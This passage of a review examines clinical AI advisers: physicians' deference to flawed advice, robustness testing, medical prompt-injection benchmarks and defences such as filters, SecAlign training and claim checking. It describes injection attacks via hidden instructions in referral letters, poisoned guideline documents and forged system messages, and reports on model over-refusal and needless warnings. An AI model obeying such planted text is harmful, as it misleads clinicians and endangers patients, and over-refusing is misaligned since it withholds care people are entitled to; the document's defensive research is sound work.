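Lack of time is the usual explanation for why clinicians miss flawed advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. The Pakistani trial's MedPath registration also lists fatigue and financial incentives that reward speed as possible causes. These factors are all plausible, but the trial did not vary any of them. Its physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice, so their review can fail even without severe time pressure.

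Checking the advice also takes time that the tool was supposed to save. In a randomized trial of patient-management decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). A hospital that buys an AI adviser to shorten appointments may leave its doctors too little time to review the advice.

A well-written explanation makes a recommendation more believable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models, unlike older decision software, attach one to whatever they recommend. A doctor can check the explanation against what she knows, but she may have little to check it against when the subject is unfamiliar. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

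Xu and colleagues found that experienced primary care physicians were much more resilient to AI mistakes. The very experienced radiologists also did better than the inexperienced ones, though they still lost 37 points. Barrit and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience, and an older study, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* attributes to Povyakalo and colleagues, found the reverse. It tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, the least discriminating readers found between one and two more cancers per 100, while the six most discriminating readers found 14 or 15 fewer. Experience probably helps a doctor recognise some errors, but a hospital shouldn't treat a senior reviewer as a reliable safeguard.

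Xu's team found that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Many products show the AI's suggestion first. Doctronic's doctors, for example, receive the chatbot's assessment and plan before the video call, so a manipulated note could influence which questions they ask the patient. A doctor who has already read "muscular back pain" may not ask about fever or weight loss, which could be evidence that the note is wrong.

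Doctors may also have a legal reason to follow the software's advice. Research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) found that doctors who disagree could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Yet doctors are also responsible for deciding when to override the software, which Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors call an "almost superhuman" burden, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). A doctor who feels that only disagreement needs justifying will tend to agree in doubtful cases, which are the cases an attacker would choose.

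### Would it help to judge the case first?

One possible remedy is to have doctors record their own answers before they see the tool's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a retrieval-based system, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

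Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 of them. So even after committing to an answer, they gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA's answer differed.

That looks better than the result for the radiologists, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to answering before seeing the advice. Everyone in the study answered first, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice from the start. Some of the improvement may also have come from thinking about the question twice.

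*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. In both orders, physicians diagnosed cases better than they did with conventional resources. The trial measured overall performance, so it doesn't show which order protects better against manipulated advice. The case for clinicians judging first therefore rests mainly on Xu and colleagues' finding about deference. Judging first is a sensible precaution, but there is no good estimate of how much harm it would prevent in an attack.

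Recording a doctor's first answer also lets the hospital see when the tool changed the doctor's mind. If several doctors switched from the correct apixaban dose to the same wrong one in the same week, someone could investigate. A record of only the final orders would not show this pattern.

However, a clinician's judgement is independent of the tool's advice only if it is based on independent information. If someone has falsified the kidney result in the referral letter, Mrs Calder's doctor will work out the wrong dose on her own, and the tool will then give the same one. To catch the error, the doctor would need to repeat the blood test or call the clinic.

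### Do sources and explanations help?

In Chanda and colleagues' study, showing sources helped physicians check CORA's answers in some ways. When physicians judged that at least one passage supported an answer, that answer was more likely to be correct. They were also much more willing to accept a correction when they saw support for it.

The same signal misled them when CORA was wrong.

| Situation | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw a supporting citation |
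|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the 35% has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign supporting citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it. The results therefore don't prove that citations caused doctors to give in, but they do show that a doctor can read the cited text, judge that it supports the answer, and still end up wrong.

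The physicians in that study were misled by passages that discussed the right disease or drug but did not answer the question. No passage could truly support a wrong answer. An attacker who edits the hospital's guideline library can create more convincing support for one, because the altered guideline actually states the false dose.

*AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations meant to show what the model relied on did not remove the effect.

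### A warning light beside the advice

The clearest evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models.

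The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. If the errors in the two trials lowered scores by similar amounts, the cues reversed about half of the loss, though the interval is consistent with anything from a tenth to nearly all of it. The newer trial tested the cues only together, so it can't show whether the accuracy figure contributed. A high figure might make some doctors trust a wrong answer more.

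An attack could get past the traffic light more easily than the trial's planted errors did. Veeva's registry entry for the trial lists the three rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which also gave the advice. The trial's errors were in the recommendations, which the rating models could check against an accurate case. If the case itself contained a forged test result or a hidden instruction, all three might be misled along with the adviser and turn the light green. A doctor who had learned to rely on the light might then check less than she would have without it.

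Teaching physicians about the limits of AI looks insufficient on its own. The physicians in both trials had received this training, and wrong advice still affected them. Neither trial included untrained physicians, though, so the training may have helped somewhat.

### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can test its own reviewers by giving them simulated patients and planting wrong advice in some of the cases. After a patient-monitoring experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses, researchers at Ohio State University similarly recommend evaluating the software and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor output (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*). Chanda and colleagues also want studies to report results separately for cases where the system is wrong, because a rise in average accuracy can hide them.

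How often doctors agree with a tool in normal use is a poor measure of whether they would notice manipulated advice. In the first months of Doctronic's Utah pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. The recommendations could have been good, the doctors could have been too trusting, or both. Tests with deliberately planted errors can separate these explanations, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch all 20 errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

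## What does robustness mean here, and how is it tested?

A clinical adviser is robust if it is both stable and responsive. It is stable if its advice stays the same when something irrelevant to the right treatment changes, even if an attacker made the change. It is responsive if its advice changes in the right way when a clinically relevant fact changes.

A tool that advises on Mrs Calder's apixaban dose has to be both responsive and stable. If she already meets one of the other two criteria for the lower dose, the correct dose halves on her 80th birthday, and the tool has to change its answer that day. It should also give the same answer whether the referral letter is curt or chatty, and whether or not the letter contains a hidden instruction to recommend a higher dose.

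Let $x$ be the tool's input before a change and $x'$ the input afterwards, and let $y$ and $y'$ be the correct advice for the real patient at those two times. If $f$ is the tool, it has to satisfy

$$f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ if } y' = y, \qquad f(x') = y' \ \text{ if } y' \neq y.$$

A stable tool is of little use unless it also changes its answer when it should. A tool that refuses every question is perfectly stable, because nothing an attacker writes can change its answer, but it will never tell Mrs Calder's doctor that the dose should change.

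The two demands conflict when someone forges a fact. If the kidney result in the letter is false, Mrs Calder's condition hasn't changed, so a stable tool should ignore the result. But a genuine new result could be written in exactly the same way, and a responsive tool should act on it. No tool can do both from the text alone, so it would need to compare the letter with another source, such as the laboratory's own record.

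### Advice that should stay the same

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stability by rewriting descriptions of patients. They had GPT-4o swap or remove the patient's gender, or make the patient's words more colourful or more uncertain. Before changing gender, they excluded cases containing terms that made gender relevant. Five models and ten physicians then made three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral.

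GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient's language was colourful.

Some of the rewrites may have altered the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, while the models lost between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). This comparison favors the physicians because the cases were selected for their stability. The models' losses still matter because most physicians saw no reason to change their decision in these cases. MedGemma-27B was the most stable model but also the least accurate on the original text, so its small loss may only reflect more consistent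 errors.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Changes that add no medical information can also affect a diagnosis. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models changed their answers in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases when researchers repeated or paraphrased evidence already in the case, or added irrelevant text.

Testers need medical judgement to decide which changes are irrelevant. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark in which models predict patients' risk of death and healthcare costs. A model is considered equitable if its predictions stay the same when only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity changes. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Predicting different risks of death for a man and a woman isn't necessarily wrong, though, because women live longer on average. Different predictions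 for two patients who differ only in race are harder to justify.

### Advice that should change

Body weight is a simple example of a relevant fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner. The answer is 1,500 units for a 50 kg patient and 3,000 units for a 100 kg patient. A tool that gives the same answer for both patients is dangerous, even though its answers are stable.

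*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested responsiveness in 28 models. The researchers wrote 467 questions from official prescribing recommendations. Of these, 284 describe a fixed case. The other 183 change a fact, such as the patient's age, kidney function or pregnancy, that determines whether a safety rule applies. Most of these 183 form pairs with the same drug options but different correct answers.

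| Model | Fixed cases correct | Changed-fact cases correct | Both cases in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 20.0% |

All 28 models did worse on the changed-fact questions. A model can answer a fixed case by remembering that a drug is risky for older people, without checking the patient's age. Most models had particular trouble dropping a warning that no longer applied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 62.0% of cases where the new fact made a warning necessary, but only 35.3% of cases where it made one unnecessary. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the new fact, yet the final answer kept the old warning. This error can deprive a patient of a useful drug, even though it may look safe.

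The results for pairs are worse than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.9% of individual cases right, so if its successes on the two cases in a pair were unrelated, it would get both right about $0.699^2 \approx 49\%$ of the time, which is almost exactly what it did. Someone who understood the rule would do better, because knowing when the rule applies answers both questions. However, the scoring is strict, because some questions have several correct options and a model that missed one of them got no credit.

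### The cost of refusing

Some models refuse many legitimate questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In a set of rare-disease cases, the model declined nearly all that involved inherited metabolic disorders. Other models rarely refuse. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

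A model that refuses more harmless instructions isn't necessarily safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, but a model's refusal rate on these was almost unrelated to how often it obeyed harmful ones (correlation −0.10).

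A model can also be too cautious without refusing to answer, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tested models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients. Such a model would be too cautious if it labelled a recommendation "unsupported" when the evidence partly supports it and a specialist ought to consider it.

### Average-case reliability and worst-case security

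Average-case reliability is how well a tool does on the cases that normally turn up. Worst-case security is how badly it can do on inputs that an attacker chooses. If $L$ measures the harm in an answer, $D$ is the ordinary mix of cases and $A$ is every input the attacker could produce, then the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(f(x))\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{x \in A} L(f(x)).$$

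A tester can estimate the average quality of a system's answers from a sample, but the sample only shows that the worst possible answer is at least as bad as the worst one found. Even if every sampled answer is good, the system could still give a bad one.

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) reports average and lowest scores for 11 models on 690 written scenarios, many of them deliberately misleading or incomplete. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 but never scored below 0.53. A hospital choosing between the two would pick a different model depending on whether it compared average or lowest scores.

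This evidence doesn't justify preferring GPT-3.5 Turbo, because a lowest score can depend on a single answer and a single grade. The lowest score also tends to fall as testers add scenarios, so lowest scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. All nine researchers work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company.

### Two ways to count harm

Testers who attack a model also have to decide which bad answers count. *MPIB*, the benchmark for medical prompt injection, grades the harm in each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical) and reports two rates. Its attack success rate is the share of attacked cases with a grade of 2 or more, which means at least moderate harm. Its clinical harm event rate is the share with a grade of 3 or more, which means serious harm. For $n$ attacked cases with grades $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, the rate at threshold $k$ is

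$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge k].$$

Most other studies define attack success as getting the output the attacker wanted, so their rates are not comparable with this one.

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Testers attack two systems 200 times each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm or worse | 80 | 50 |
| Severe harm | 12 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 25% |
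| Clinical harm event rate | 6% | 15% |

System B looks safer by attack success rate, but it does severe harm two and a half times as often as System A. The choice depends on how much worse a severe failure is than a moderate one. If a severe failure is $w$ times as bad, the total harm is $68 + 12w$ for A and $20 + 30w$ for B, so A does less harm when $w$ is above about 2.7. Most people would presumably consider a fatal bleed more than 2.7 times as bad as a misleading sentence about side effects, and would choose A.

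Something similar happened in the benchmark's own results. These are three models' results on 64 cases in which an attacker had altered a retrieved document:

| Model | Moderate harm or worse | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 38 (59.4%) | 1 (1.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 (59.4%) | 24 (37.5%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 46 (71.9%) | 10 (15.6%) |

Qwen and Llama have the same attack success rate, but Llama caused severe harm far more often. Mixtral looks worse than Llama on one of these measures and better on the other.

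### How far to trust the benchmark

*MPIB* contains 9,697 cases, but only 644 are direct attacks and 582 are indirect attacks. The rest are ordinary medical questions and borderline cases, some of which began as attacks that the quality checks found too weak. The main experiment tested each of 13 open-weight models on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks from a reserved portion of the cases. Without added defences, direct attacks led to severe harm in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model, and indirect attacks did so in 1.6% to 64.1%.

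All the direct attacks concern medication or emergencies, where a mistake can easily be severe, while all the indirect attacks concern general health information or guidelines. Direct injection therefore isn't necessarily more dangerous.

The percentages are also shaky. Another LLM, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded the answers, and the benchmark counts an unreadable grade as severe harm. Meditron-7B's 98.5% represents 66 of the 67 direct attacks, but other figures in the paper imply that the judge gave readable grades for only 8 of the 67 and rated 7 of those 8 severe. For the three models in the table above, unreadable grades account for at most two cases each.

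Readable grades also depended heavily on the judge. Qwen-2.5-72B graded 71.9% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to direct attacks as severely harmful, a smaller Qwen model graded 20.9% that way, and Mixtral-8x7B graded none that way. A large Llama model ranked the 13 models in much the same order as the main judge, but the smaller judges did not. Two physicians graded 300 answers and agreed fairly well with each other. Their grades don't show which judge is right, because the benchmark's developers treat them as a check on agreement between physicians, not as a calibration of the judge.

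### How testers look for failures

Clinicians can write difficult cases by hand. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to do this. They wrote 376 prompts and ran each on four versions of ChatGPT. Medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. They judged 72 of the 448 responses about treatment plans inappropriate, and 33 of those 72 could have harmed someone who followed them.

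People writing test prompts can think of situations that a program probably wouldn't. One participant asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, and GPT-4 wrote it. But people write prompts slowly, and a few hundred prompts cover a tiny part of medicine.

Rerunning the same prompts after an update can show what it has broken. GPT-4 gave fewer inappropriate responses than GPT-3.5 (16.5% against 25.8%), but 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled well got an inappropriate response from at least one newer version. Those 81 are 29% of the prompts GPT-3.5 had handled well, not 21.5% as the paper's abstract states, which is their share of all prompts. Some of these failures would have happened by chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run and a failure by any of the three newer versions counted.

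Some projects involve many more clinicians. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months, though nearly half were in their first two years of residency. The project also assembled about 10,000 hostile medical questions in Chinese and trained its model on them. Such training can make a model safer, but the same questions can then no longer be used to test it fairly.

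Automated search tests more wordings and can try thousands overnight. A program rewrites a case, sends it to the tool, has another model grade the answer, and starts the next round from the versions that produced the worst answers. The DTap tests of hospital agents worked roughly like this. But such a search finds only the failures that its grader detects. In Feier and colleagues' study, GPT-5 graded the answers first, including its own, and people then checked about a tenth of them. They found that GPT-5 gave too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. Most of their corrections concerned dangerous situations such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions.

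A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, so testers can compare models and easily repeat the test after each update. One such benchmark, MedGuard, has 1,000 expert-checked questions. According to UVA Research News, the 16 models tested did consistently better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard's safety questions. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison.

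Static benchmarks use fixed questions, which can leak into training data and can't adapt to the model's answers. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls these benchmarks "an insufficient and often misleading proxy" for trustworthiness. A benchmark may also test the wrong threat. Goh and colleagues describe MedSafetyBench, which includes harmful requests, such as asking for the best opioid dose to get a patient addicted. A model that refuses all of these might still follow a hidden instruction in Mrs Calder's letter when the doctor asks an innocent question.

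Testing the whole product means sending attacks through the same route as real documents and checking what reaches the clinician or the chart. For a false document in a guideline library, the chance of harm then depends on the filters and the clinician as well as on the two stages described earlier:

$$P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{model misled}) \times P(\text{filters miss it}) \times P(\text{clinician acts}),$$

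where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. *MPIB* measures only the second, because every indirect case already includes the false document. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, a model that fails 40% of the time becomes a product that fails 5% of the time. The last value is not far-fetched, given that specialists in Barrit and colleagues' experiment made the harmful choice about half the time.

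A test of the model alone would also have missed the problem with saved notes in Doctronic's chatbot. But tests of the whole product are slow, and outside testers often lack permission to run enough attacks to estimate how often they succeed.

### Do the test cases resemble practice?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that had appeared by September 2025. Only 11 (33%) used scenarios that a clinician might plausibly present to a model in routine work. Three mixed plausible and implausible scenarios, and 19 used only implausible ones. In 15 of those 19, the scenarios were implausible because they involved deliberate deception, such as instructions hidden in an image. These studies include Lee and colleagues' prompt-injection study, Clusmann and colleagues' work with cancer images, and Omar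 and colleagues' work with invented blood tests.

This criticism is fair if someone uses such a study to predict how often a tool will fail in an ordinary clinic, but it is weak when applied to a security test, because an attacker's letter is deceptive by design. The reviewers say that the two kinds of test answer different questions and that developers need both. For an attack, it makes more sense to ask whether the attacker could get the text into the input and whether a clinician who saw it would be suspicious. *MPIB* checked part of this by having two physicians rate 100 of its generated passages for clinical plausibility, and the average rating was 4.19 out of 5.

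An earlier gender-swapping study by Gourabathina and colleagues tested whether a model would give two similar patients different advice. The review also counts this study as implausible, since no clinician would ask a model to change a patient's gender. But similar patients do get different advice in real clinics, where no one sees both cases side by side.

Two other gaps matter more for AI systems that advise clinicians. Nearly all the studies tested isolated prompts, whereas a real diagnosis develops as new results arrive. The review also left out tools that only summarise, so it offers little evidence about AI scribes.

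### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tool passes 300 independent trials without a failure. The calculation used for the 250 Utah renewals gives an upper 95% bound on the true failure rate, $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

For any large number of trials $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$. So 300 clean trials are compatible with a tool that fails once in every 100 uses, or 100 times a year in a hospital that asks it 10,000 questions a year. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

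The trials also have to be independent. If the testers ran 10 cases 30 times each, and the tool always gave the same answer to the same case, they would have only 10 independent trials, and the bound would be about 26%. The bound would also apply only to cases like the ones they sampled and to the version they tested. If the grader missed half of all failures, the true bound would be about twice as high.

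*MPIB* tested three more models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5. The judge found no severe harm in GPT-5.5's answers to 64 indirect attacks, which puts the upper bound on its rate of severe harm at 4.6% if the cases are independent and the judge is right. But the judge also classed 52 of the 64 answers as refusals and graded 26 as moderately harmful, so at least 14 refusals were still moderately harmful. GPT-5.5 seems to have avoided severe harm largely by declining to answer. Under direct attacks, the same judge found severe harm in 62.7% of GPT-5.5's answers.

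None of these bounds applies to an attacker who adapts, because they hold only for inputs from the same source as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A tool that fails on one wording in a million would pass 300 random trials 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who found that wording could exploit it every day.

Testers can bound the success rate of adaptive attacks by counting attackers instead of prompts. Suppose 30 independent teams each spend a week trying to make a tool recommend a dangerous dose, and all of them fail. The chance that another such team would succeed in a week is then below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This is a much weaker assurance than 300 clean trials appear to give, and the testing costs far more. The bound also doesn't apply to a more skilled team or one that has a month.

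## Which defences work, and how well?

Developers can defend a clinical AI adviser at four points: the text that goes into the model, the model itself, the software around it, and the advice or order that comes out. A good defence stops attacks without making the tool refuse valid questions, discard useful information or answer too slowly.

Published results tend to overstate how well a defence works. Defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt their methods to the defence, according to *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

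### Filtering and labelling the input

The simplest defences change the prompt. Developers can warn the model that the patient's record may contain instructions, put markers around the record, or repeat the real task after it. A filter is a separate program, often another model, that inspects the text first and blocks the whole document or removes the suspicious part.

*The Model Knows Better* compared seven existing defences on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. The researchers added a passage to the end of each patient's description that argued for a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model an instruction and six used persuasion, such as citing a consensus of specialists. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the one the attacker had chosen.

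The study focused on multi-agent systems, where one planted passage reaches every model in the discussion. In MDAgents, which uses one agent or a team depending on the case's complexity, attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time with Qwen3.8-27B and 60.9% with the older Llama-3.3-70B. Attacks on a single model succeeded 28.7% and 52.2% of the time, respectively, so discussion gave no consistent protection.

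The table shows the results for MDAgents. Accuracy is the share of questions it answered correctly when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Accuracy, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 90.5% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
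| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 90.5% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (filter) | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (trained model) | – | – | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| The researchers' own defence | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that gave an instruction but had no effect on the six persuasive kinds. When it detects an attack, it also blocks the whole record, so the doctor gets no answer. PromptArmor deletes only the text it flags as injected, so the system can still answer. It was the best of the existing defences, but notes citing a specialist consensus still succeeded 32% of the time with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Charts normally include specialists' treatment recommendations, which makes injected ones hard for a filter to detect.

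*MPIB* tested simpler defences on 13 open-weight models. On average, a small LLM that rewrote the user's question reduced severe harm from direct attacks from 80% to 69%. A similar step for retrieved documents reduced severe harm from indirect attacks from 28% to 25%. A system prompt that told the model to put the developer's instructions first made no difference to direct attacks on average, and raised the refusal rate for harmless questions from 9.6% to 11.5%. For one medical model, Meditron-70B, that rate rose from 16% to 33%. *MPIB* presents these defences as baselines for comparison, not as tools ready for hospitals.

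Software can also record where each document came from, separately from any source named in its text. Mrs Calder's referral letter might cite a national heart society, while the log shows that someone uploaded it through the patient portal. The tool could then apply stricter rules to uploaded text, and the doctor could see that the advice depends on that text. After an attack, the hospital could find every answer that used the same letter. But a source label can't show whether the contents are true, and a letter from a clinic's real account may be false if someone has broken into it. No one seems to have measured how much such labels reduce harmful advice.

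### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

StruQ (2024) puts untrusted text in its own section of the model's input and trains the model to follow only the instructions outside that section. SecAlign (2024) builds on this by training the model to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over answers that follow instructions injected into the untrusted text.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, explain the method with an example in which the user asks for a recipe. The untrusted text contains the word "omelette" and a stray question about the origins of yoga. The good answer, $y_w$, is a recipe, and the bad answer, $y_l$, is about yoga. For any answer $y$ to the full input $x$, the score

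$$r(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

is higher the more likely that answer has become in the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, compared with a fixed copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

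SecAlign's developers reported almost no loss of usefulness, but Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found a large loss. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the untrusted text, so models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained this way completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, compared with 59.8% for the original model.

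Planting about half of the instructions at the start raised the figure to 84.5%. The researchers also trained the model on its own answers, because answers from an older model had lowered its quality. With both changes, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The largest loss on any of eight measures of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points.

The medical results in the table above are much worse. Even without an attack, the same trained model was wrong far more often, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Even the two kinds of attack that gave an instruction succeeded in 69% and 79% of cases. The reason isn't clear, but the training examples may partly explain it. A model can ignore a question about yoga and still write a good recipe, but the medical passages were about the question the model had to answer.

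*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work by Geng and colleagues showing that claimed expertise can override the order in which deployed models prioritise instructions. This is a further problem for clinical systems because clinical text contains many such claims, most of them genuine.

### Checking claims against the patient's findings

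The defence proposed in *The Model Knows Better* doesn't search for attacks. The researchers noticed that a model that had followed a false passage would usually reject it, in 84% to 89% of cases, when they asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. Their defence runs after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
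2. A larger model decides whether any judgement supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

Among injections that had fooled a system, the first step handled 97% correctly, the second passed on 96% of those records, and the third rejected 87% of the false passages. Together, that comes to

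$$0.97 \times 0.96 \times 0.87 \approx 81\%.$$

On *MPIB*'s poisoned documents, the defence reduced severe harm for MDAgents with Llama from 10.0% to 2.1%. It was less effective against an attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. These attacks succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The 27% to 35% rates are a better guide to a determined attack than the 3.7% and 7.4% in the table.

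The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records. It barely changes accuracy when there is no attack, but the records used to test this contained few expert opinions that the system needed. When true advice was added, the defence removed roughly two thirds of its benefit. A true note recommending the right answer raised accuracy for MDAgents with Qwen from 89.3% to 98.1% without the defence, but only to 92.6% with it. On the hardest set of questions, the note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence and to 52% with it.

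The checker keeps only the judgements it can confirm, so it deletes good advice most often on subjects where the model's knowledge is weakest. Referral letters exist largely to pass on that kind of advice. Good advice may survive more often in real letters than in the test notes if the letters include the specialist's reasons and test results.

The defence also accepts every finding as true. If someone forges Mrs Calder's kidney result, the checker will use the false number as evidence.

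### Reading the model's internal state

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks by examining the model's internal activity. As an LLM processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a second model to turn these into ordinary language, which they call the LLM's "thoughts", although the second model may add guesses. A third model, the judge, checked either the thoughts or the answer for signs of manipulation. It wasn't given the original record, so text planted there couldn't manipulate it directly.

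The team tested Gemma-3-27B, a model from 2025, on 50 hospital discharge summaries and 19 medical images. One attack made the model write a reassuring summary that left out the patient's diagnoses. The other made it recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine while appearing neutral. The team wrote each attack either as a plain-language style guide or prescribing note, or as a forged system message.

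| Attack | Form | Caught in text: thoughts / answer | Caught in images: thoughts / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Plain language | 98% / 4% | 95% / 21% |
| Leave out diagnoses | Forged system message | 90% / 2% | 79% / 32% |
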